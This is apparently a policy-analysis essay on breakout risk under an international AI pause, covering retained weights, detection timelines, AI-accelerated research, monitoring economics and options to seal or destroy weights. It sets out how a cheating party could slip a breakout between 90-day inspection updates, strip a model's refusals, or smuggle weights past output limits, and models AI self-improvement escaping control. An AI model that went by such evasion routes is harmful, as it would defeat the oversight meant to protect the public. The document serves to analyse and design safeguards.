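A party breaking the agreement can train with more than 10^23 FLOP. The cases use that figure because it is the draft's limit and there is no good evidence on how much more compute a given dangerous ability would require. Even in the high case, breakout from retained weights takes less than the two to three years that some supporters of a pause want.

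### When others would notice

In the middle case, the party prepares until day 90, finishes its three training runs on days 101, 126 and 151, and has its model on day 165.

| What others notice | Day | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and purchases, halfway through preparation | 45 | 120 days |
| The first training run, as it ends | 101 | 64 days |
| The second training run, as it ends | 126 | 39 days |
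| The third training run, as it ends | 151 | 14 days |

Preparation takes more than half of the total time and is the hardest part to recognise. People who write practice tasks and checkers look like any other software team. An agreement that permits small post-training runs would give a laboratory a legitimate reason to have the team, the tasks and the software in place. The party could then finish preparing before it broke any rule, and others would have at most 75 days to respond after the first violation.

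Under the MIRI draft, governments update their registers of chip clusters every 90 days, so a breakout that took 29 days, as in the low case, could start and finish between two updates. Continuous monitoring of declared facilities might still catch it, but the draft gives governments 120 days at the start to locate their chips and move them into those facilities. A company that was ready on the first day could make four 29-day attempts in that time. This is a reason to freeze work on the strongest retained models before the agreement takes effect.

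An open breakout is easier to notice because the party expels the inspectors or blocks their cameras. But if the party has already prepared, the other parties can act only during the training and testing that remain. The draft concentrates chips in known places partly so that other governments can disable them there.

### Different targets

#### A narrow ability to cause harm

A party that wants help with only one kind of weapon may not need reinforcement learning. The largest biology fine-tuning run described earlier took 17 hours on two chips, so training adds little to the total time. Finding good documents and people who can judge the model's answers might take anywhere from days to many months.

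Once the model is ready, the party would still have to do the laboratory work, so governments may have a fair amount of warning time. But governments would have to look for laboratories and materials, because the computation would be over before anyone noticed it.

#### Autonomous cyber operations

For some cyber thresholds, the breakout time may already be zero. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Whoever holds those weights does not need to train the model further to reach that threshold, and might only have to remove its refusals and build or copy a scaffold.

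An agreement might define the prohibited ability differently, but a limit on new training comes too late for any threshold that a retained model has already crossed. A breakout would then take only as long as someone needs to steal the weights or get permission to use them.

#### Automated AI research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds for AI agents. Agents cross the first if they automate most of a company's research, meaning that losing them would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. They cross the second, which is closer to a breakout, if they can improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with little compute and only a handful of people with general technical skills.

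"Little compute" here means less than a hundred times what the leading developers use for training. If they use 10^26 FLOP, the definition allows up to 10^28. At the draft's speed, 10^28 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s 3.2 years. A model could therefore cross this threshold in a world without a cap and still be unable to improve itself much on the chips available to a party under a cap. Clymer and colleagues add that models may never cross the threshold.

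The middle case of 165 days is probably too short for this target. It assumes that a party knows what to train for and can check the results, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested still failed at open-ended research. Fixing that might take several kinds of training or a better base model, and nobody knows which.

### Whether a retained model speeds up its own improvement

All the cases so far assume that people do the preparation and repairs at their usual pace, but a strong retained model could do some of this work. The effect depends on how much of the work it can take over. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same,

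overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much speeding up one part of a program speeds up the whole. Suppose the model makes 80 per cent of the preparation, testing and repair ten times as fast. All the preparation, testing and repair together would then take 28 per cent of the original time. In the middle case, preparation falls from 90 days to 25, and testing and repair fall from 42 days to 12. The three training runs still take 33 days, so the total is 70 days instead of 165. Even if the model did all the other work instantly, the party would still need 33 days for the runs.

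Something like this is already happening at Anthropic, where human review of AI-written code has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder's account of the company's *When AI builds itself*.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share of work led by AI can grow much faster than the pace of research if the remaining steps are slow. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the company's August risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

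#### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

A one-off doubling of speed would be serious enough, but the greater fear is that each improvement makes the next one come faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent. Better algorithms affect the rate of further discoveries in two ways. They do so directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder to find, and also by making AI models more capable at research. The total is

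feedback = direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research).

If the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed. Below 1, the growth rate falls over time. With a direct effect of 0.3, for example, and 0.8 and 0.5 for the two links through capability, the total is 0.7. Every improvement still helps with the next, but by too little to keep up the pace. (These three values are invented.)

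Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They find that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual effect since coding agents appeared at about 9 per cent, and they think it has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

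This is compatible with Anthropic's figures, because Claude can lead a growing share of the work while the feedback stays below the threshold. A breakout doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. At 9 per cent per point, a model ten points stronger than another would make its holder's research about 2.4 times as productive (1.09^10). A year of research could then take five months, if chips and experiments didn't delay it.

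Bottlenecks might well slow a breakout under a cap. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, data and training compute as possible bottlenecks, and a cap directly restricts at least one of them. Using AIs to do research also takes a lot of chips. An OpenAI chart discussed by Willison (2026) shows the median human researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day by late August 2026. At $2 an hour per chip, $600 would rent twelve H100s for a full day. The price of using a model covers more than chip rent, so the real number is probably lower, but a hundred human researchers with this much AI help could still occupy several hundred chips. A party with a small hidden cluster would have to choose between running AI researchers and training the model.

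#### What agents have added to a well-studied task

METR tested how much AI agents can contribute to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each one-per-cent speed-up took about 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the full 33-fold speed-up would have taken around 5,600 hours, or nearly three years for one person.

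METR then gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. The human contestants had probably already found most of the easy improvements, which may explain why the models added so little when agents had beaten human experts at similar tasks in the other experiments. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit. On this view, a retained model would help most with work that nobody has optimised yet. A newly assembled weapons programme would have a good deal of such work, more than a leading AI company's training software would.

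It may also be hard to tell from outside when the feedback becomes dangerous. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements start to compound once AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. This can happen before progress visibly speeds up, and it isn't tied to a particular level of capability. Compounding also depends on the length of a development cycle. A party that can train and test a new version every week may see it when a slower party with equally good weights would not, and an inspector who tested only the AI's abilities would miss that difference.

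### How breakout time changes during a pause

The estimates so far describe a breakout at one moment. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks what happens to the available time as a pause goes on. Two countries have stopped advancing their AI, and the follower is six months behind the leader. It secretly resumes, partly through its own research and partly by copying what the leader already knows. Copying is fast while the gap is wide and slows as it closes. In the simplest version of the model,

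catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and u is the initial speed of copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research. If copying is four times as fast at first and closes 13.4 per cent of the gap each month, catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

The full model adds growing compute and research that becomes more productive as the AI improves. Gan assumes installed compute doubles every six months and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. The gap between the countries stays the same during the pause, but each month the follower would have more chips for a secret programme. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

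#### The price of monitoring

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower. If inspectors would on average make m findings a month during a breakout, the chance that they catch it within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−m × w).

In Gan's example a country values cooperation at 2.5, an undetected breakout at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. It gets the value of the open race if it is caught. Cooperation is the better choice if

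m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383.

The required monitoring is therefore inversely proportional to the window. It is 0.032 findings a month with a window of 12 months, and 0.067 with 5.74 months. In the example, neither country would pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, because beyond that they would be better off racing. The required monitoring reaches this limit when the window is 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. A delay of two months between discovering a violation and responding to it brings this forward to month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring pushes it back to month 31.8.

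Catching up takes less time when countries have similar resources. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the example, those countries could never agree on a pause at the standard cost.

These dates depend on numbers Gan chose for illustration, including the values of winning and losing. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss. But in Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause, and the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final capability level first.

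The minimum monitoring needed to deter a breakout is more worrying, because inspectors would catch one within the window only 32 per cent of the time. That makes cheating unprofitable for a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but it would not deter one that misjudges them or is desperate. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10 per cent over 12 months, inspectors would need to average 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

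#### Where retained weights enter the model

Gan's model represents retained weights only through the capability level at which each country has stopped and how productive that level makes its research. Research productivity rises tenfold across the capability scale, which runs from 0 to 1, so models 0.3 lower would make research half as fast. One could represent deleting the strongest weights this way. But the model leaves out the quick gain that a first round of reinforcement learning or a better scaffold can give existing weights. Capability in the model rises gradually, at a rate set mostly by compute and by copying from the leader.

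A breakout from retained weights could therefore leave a shorter window than Gan calculates. If a party has finished preparing and needs only the middle case's 75 days of training and testing, the same formula requires about 0.155 findings a month, nearly three times the highest rate either country would accept.

However, the window for such a breakout might not shrink as Gan describes. In Gan's model, every secret programme gets faster as compute grows, but extra chips do little to speed up reinforcement learning on long tasks, because most of the time is spent waiting for attempts to finish. Extra chips would do far more for a party that has to pretrain. If a country went from 10,000 to 160,000 chips during a two-year pause, the pretraining run in the middle case would fall from 340 days to 21. Its total time with fresh pretraining would fall from 625 days to 306, while the time from retained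 weights would stay at about 165. The head start from retained weights would shrink from 15 months to less than five, so deleting them late in the pause would delay a breakout much less than deleting them at the beginning.

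## Whether to keep, restrict or destroy the weights

Deleting weights delays a breakout most at the start of a pause, so governments would have to decide what to do with the strongest existing models while still negotiating. They could let owners keep using the weights freely, allow use only in monitored facilities, lock the weights away under joint custody, or destroy them.

### The four options

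The MIRI draft comes close to allowing free use of existing models. Owners may keep running models that predate the cap, but the limit on post-training still applies, and any cluster of more than sixteen H100s must be in a monitored facility. The draft provides for a register of chips but not of weights, so an owner could copy a model or send it abroad.

Under the monitored-use option, the weights could run only in buildings where inspectors also control what leaves. A limit on outgoing data works well if the service is small. A 10,000-token answer is about 40 kilobytes, so a facility that sends out 10,000 of them a day could be limited to 400 megabytes a day. A thief would then need more than four years to smuggle out DeepSeek-V3's 670 gigabytes of weights, even if nothing else were sent. A public service that sends out ten million such answers a day would need a daily limit of 400 gigabytes,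 and the thief could finish in under two days. The option therefore suits a model with a few approved users much better than a public chatbot. Inspectors would also have to stop people from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Under joint custody, no single government could use the weights. The custodians would encrypt them and divide up the key. A standard method treats the key as a number, K, and gives each custodian a different point on a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at K. Any two custodians can then work out the line and find K, but one custodian alone learns nothing about K, because many lines pass through a single point. (Real systems use whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, which makes a single point completely uninformative.) If the line is replaced with a parabola, finding K takes three custodians. With five custodians and a parabola, neither the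 United States nor China could unlock the weights alone, and neither could stop the other custodians from doing so. If three of the five destroyed their points, nobody could read the encrypted copy again.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, mentions related proposals in which countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. Nuclear inspectors already use physical seals routinely. Scher and colleagues cite more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities worldwide.

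Destroying the weights means deleting every copy, including backups, versions saved during training, and fine-tuned variants. An agreement would also have to settle whether this covers smaller models trained on the deleted model's outputs.

| Option | What the owner can still do | When use could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Free use | Run, copy and train the model within the cap | Use never stops |
| Monitored facilities | Run the model in approved places | Use never stops |
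| Sealed storage | Nothing without the other custodians | Within days |
| Destruction | Nothing | After a new training run |

Another option is to keep a model but remove its dangerous knowledge. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this might be feasible after one to five years of research, with inspectors re-running part of the chips' work to confirm it. They consider current techniques insufficient and warn that the problem may have no solution for advanced models. Filtering the training data works better, but only for models that nobody has trained yet.

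### Switching a model off

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

The government believed someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could also find them.

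The dispute ended quickly. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the government eased some of the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, so it evidently still had the weights.

A suspension like this does very little to prevent breakout. It cuts off customers, but the company can still run the model on its own computers, train it further, and restart the public service almost at once. Because a suspension is so easy to reverse, a mistaken one does fairly little harm. Here the government and the company disagreed about the facts, and settling the matter took less than three weeks. If the order had been to delete the weights, the company could not have restored the model afterwards.

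### What existing proposals recommend

A proposal published online in September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, argues for destroying some existing weights. Governments would set the cap by breakout time, permitting only models that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to bring to a gravely dangerous capability, such as fully autonomous self-improvement or the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack.

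The long target is a safety margin. The author wants at least one real year for slow institutions to react, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. The author also believes that full self-improvement is only one or two years away at the current pace, so some models already in use would fail the test. The proposal would therefore destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The author gives no calculation for this choice of models and calls it a gut instinct. The author thinks a pause that kept GPT-6 might still work, but with less room for error.

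The proposal would also let the overseeing authority lower the limit later. If a leaked training method made development 20 per cent more efficient, for example, the authority might order the strongest permitted model deleted and fall back on the previous one.

The MIRI draft would leave existing models running, and Scher and colleagues don't propose destroying any weights. Miotti's ban on possessing any model above 10^24 FLOP goes much further, at least on paper.

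Finke expects that people could keep using models at least as powerful as today's, and concentrates on how an agreement should end. The agreement would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

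Retained weights would make that notice period less useful. Suppose a country with 100,000 chips gives notice and spends the four months preparing. Under the previous section's middle assumptions, it would need about 75 days after leaving to finish a breakout from retained weights. If it had to pretrain a new model first, it would need about 200 days.

In November 2025 Anthropic said it would keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Deleting those weights would break that promise, but keeping them in sealed storage would not. A treaty and the national laws that implement it could override a company's policy.

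### The case for destruction

The argument for destroying the weights depends on five premises:

1. Keeping the weights makes a breakout materially shorter.
2. Monitoring cannot make up for the lost time.
3. Inspectors can verify that the weights are gone, even though copies are cheap.
4. Open-weight models do not already give everyone nearly the same start.
5. The safety gained is worth more than what people lose.

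#### Do retained weights shorten a breakout?

By the earlier estimates, starting from retained weights instead of pretraining from scratch saves about five months for a party with 100,000 chips and almost ten years for a party with 1,000. The September proposal adds that moving from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous capability may take less time than moving from 60 to 80 per cent, because each model helps to build the next.

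Restricting chips might produce the same delay. In the proposal's purely illustrative example, allowing GPT-6 with a given limit on chips might result in the same breakout time as allowing only the older Fable 5.0 with twice that limit. Negotiators could then allow newer weights in exchange for a tighter limit on chips, or the reverse.

The trade is probably much less favourable than that. Cutting a country's chips from 100,000 to 1,000 would barely slow a breakout from retained weights, but it would add years to a pretraining run. Chip limits therefore delay a breakout far more when a party has no strong weights to start from, which is a good reason to accept the premise. However, the ten-year estimate assumes that the party has no other model to use.

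#### Could monitoring make up for it?

Inspectors have trouble telling whether anyone is training a model while it is in everyday use. Scher and colleagues are still optimistic that strong verification tools and the will to enforce the agreement would stop a rogue state even if it kept its chips. They also rely on people who might report a secret project. Their draft cancels non-disclosure agreements that would silence whistleblowers and offers them and their families asylum.

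*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, an opinion article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, is more pessimistic. It argues that nobody can inspect a model the way they can inspect a reactor, and that a halt would collapse as soon as one country suspected another of cheating. If that is right, destroying weights would be hard to verify too, because a government that can't find out what its rival does with a model can hardly be sure that the rival has deleted it.

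If every copy of a model's weights had to be destroyed, a single snapshot of a chip's memory containing those weights would prove a violation, whatever the operator said the chip was doing. While the model is legal, the same snapshot proves nothing, because the chip may be serving customers. A cheater could alter every weight slightly to change the model's digital fingerprint, so inspectors would also need a test of how closely two sets of weights resemble each other.

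Monitoring alone probably can't make up for the lost time if a model is widely used. But banning the model helps only if monitoring continues, since a hidden copy is useful only when somebody runs it.

#### Can anyone verify destruction?

Governments have verified the destruction of weapons before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and required them to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty listed these ships by name and each country supplied an inventory of its fleet. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them.

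Both treaties dealt with things that are large, easy to count and slow to replace. A navy couldn't build another battleship quickly or hide it easily. By contrast, DeepSeek-V3's weights fit on one ordinary hard disk, and copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes about an hour and a half.

The naval treaty also allowed any member to end it after about 14 years by giving two years' notice. Finke recounts that Japan did so after several members had broken the treaty's spirit or terms. The scrapped ships were still gone, and building new ones took years. But a country with 100,000 chips could repeat a deleted model's pretraining run in about a month.

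Biological weapons are a closer comparison, because a laboratory can grow a new stock from a single vial. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires countries to destroy such weapons but has no inspection system. Finke notes that Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation.

A country that destroys all its weights may be unable to prove it. Scher and colleagues mention the United Nations commission that supervised the destruction of Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, and the bombing campaign that followed in 1998 when Iraq failed to cooperate. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles. Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 but could never convince other governments that they were gone. Deleting weights in private would create the same problem.

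The MIRI draft's procedure for chips would be a sensible starting point. It treats even a broken chip as working until the technical body has certified its destruction. An agreement could likewise treat every storage device that has held a model as still holding it until inspectors have seen the device destroyed. Before the device is destroyed, they could run the declared copy of the model to check that the owner has handed over the right file.

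Honest mistakes would remain likely for a widely deployed model. If there are c copies and the owner overlooks each with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of deleting them all is

(1 − q)^c.

If an owner has a one per cent chance of overlooking each copy of the weights, the chance of finding every copy is 95 per cent with five copies, 61 per cent with 50 and 13 per cent with 200.

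The formula doesn't account for deliberate concealment. Inspectors can verify that declared copies are gone but can't show that no others exist. Deletion would still help against thieves, dishonest employees and later governments that might want to misuse a model, because it would leave fewer copies for them to take. It would offer much less protection against a government that planned to cheat from the start.

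#### Do open-weight models already give everyone the same start?

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The September proposal puts the gap at six to eight months. Its author acknowledges that even if closed models were deleted, anyone could still start from the best open-weight model already published.

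A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose governments delete the best closed model, and a party that would have used it for a breakout has to start from the best open-weight model instead. It must first cover the ground between the two. The delay is

delay = lag ÷ pace,

where the lag is the time that the frontier took to cover that ground before the pause, and the pace is the party's own speed of progress compared with the frontier's at that time. The table uses a lag of four months, and one of seven as the middle of the September estimate.

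| Pace of the party | Delay with a 4-month lag | Delay with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the old frontier's | 2 months | 3.5 months |
| The same | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half | 8 months | 14 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 28 months |

People who built the deleted model would work faster because they remember which experiments worked and can skip the ones that failed. With a large data centre, they might belong in the first row. The Australian Institute of International Affairs similarly says that knowledge can't be uninvented, citing the Chinese company SMIC, which produced advanced phone chips within a year of American controls meant to prevent this. But a secret project would probably have fewer chips and colleagues than a leading company, and no new published research to draw on, so it could easily belong in one of the lower rows.

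A party with 1,000 hidden chips would need almost ten years to repeat a pretraining run, but it would improve an open-weight model instead, so the head start largely disappears. Even with a four-month lag and progress at a quarter of the old pace, it would lose only 16 months.

Deletion would also fall well short of the two-to-three-year target. If a breakout from the closed model takes 165 days, or about five and a half months, adding four months brings the total to nine and a half. A four-month lag would stretch the total to two years only if the party progressed at about a fifth of the old frontier's pace. The agreement's limits on chips and research would have to cause most of that slowdown.

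A four-month lag can still matter if a dangerous capability first appears during it. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber risk. If no open-weight model has reached that level, deleting Astra's weights would remove a capability that nobody could replace by downloading an open-weight model. The lag is also an average over many tests, so open-weight models may be further behind on some dangerous tasks and not behind at all on others. Negotiators would need to measure the gap on the capability that worries them.

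Closed models also help open ones catch up, because developers can train on a stronger model's answers. The September proposal says Chinese companies in particular depend heavily on this. Deleting the stronger model would make the remaining gap harder to close, but so would sealing it. An agreement should in any case forbid its members from publishing stronger weights, because each new release would make deletion less useful.

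#### Is the safety worth the cost?

Open-weight models also limit what users would lose if GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 disappeared, because they are about four months behind. People could also use slightly weaker closed models, as Anthropic's other models stayed available during the June suspension. Four months of progress probably don't matter much to most users if they matter little for a breakout.

If the weights are deleted and governments later decide that development is safe, an owner with 100,000 chips could repeat the pretraining in about a month, and would then have to redo the post-training. At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a run of 10^26 would cost roughly $100 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. A large legitimate owner could therefore replace the model with a modest amount of time and money, while a small secret project might never manage to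 rebuild it. This is a good argument for destruction, but only to the extent that the secret project can't do nearly as well with open weights.

Owners would probably ask for much more than $100 million. Ghaffary and Eastland report that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, and a good part of that presumably depends on its strongest models. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government can take private property for public use if it pays compensation, and they discuss this as a way to centralise chips. The same rule might apply to weights.

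Deletion would also make the United States give up its lead, while China would lose hardly anything. Finke puts China's best models about seven months behind America's, and the September proposal names only American models. The Washington treaty avoided this kind of problem by making several navies scrap ships. The United States would need something in return, and China could offer something other than weights, such as chips or earlier inspections.

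The worst outcome would be for honest owners to delete their models while one cheater keeps a copy. Strong models have defensive uses as well as dangerous ones. Gold recalls that Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected partners, so that they could secure critical software. After deletion, defenders might need months to rebuild such a model, while the cheater would already have one. If the weights were instead sealed under five custodians, three of them could unlock the model within days, even if the cheater was one of the five and refused to help.

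Destroying the weights would also deprive researchers of models for experiments. They would need to experiment on capable models to meet some of the conditions Finke considers for ending a pause, such as explaining a model's outputs completely or paying testers to try to make it produce harmful ones. If the weights were kept in sealed storage, researchers could do this work in supervised sessions.

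Joint custody could fail if three custodians formed an alliance or thieves stole enough parts of the key. Like deletion, it doesn't protect against a copy that the owner hid before the sealing. But as long as the key stays divided, a party without a hidden copy can't use the sealed one, so its breakout would take as long as it would after deletion. For finished models that people may want again, destroying the weights seems to add too little safety to justify losing them.

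### Deleting the unused versions

The case for deletion is stronger for versions the public never uses. A company may still have a model's raw pretrained weights, copies from various stages of training, and versions without refusals. A first round of reinforcement learning could improve the raw weights a great deal, and a version without refusals would save a thief some work. Customers would lose nothing if the company deleted these versions, although researchers who study how training changes a model would want to keep some.

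These versions should also be easier to delete completely, because they have never run on thousands of servers at several cloud providers. A company may have only a few copies, and inspectors could compare its storage records with the training history to look for others.

Before announcing any deletion, governments would have to stop owners from making new copies. A treaty with a year's notice would give every owner, employee and intelligence service a year to hide a copy. The September proposal's plan to order further deletions during a pause has the same weakness, since owners would know from the start that their models might be deleted later. Sealing the finished models on the first day would reduce this risk and give the custodians time to test them. If a model turned out to need only a little training to become dangerous, three of the five custodians could destroy their parts of the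 key.
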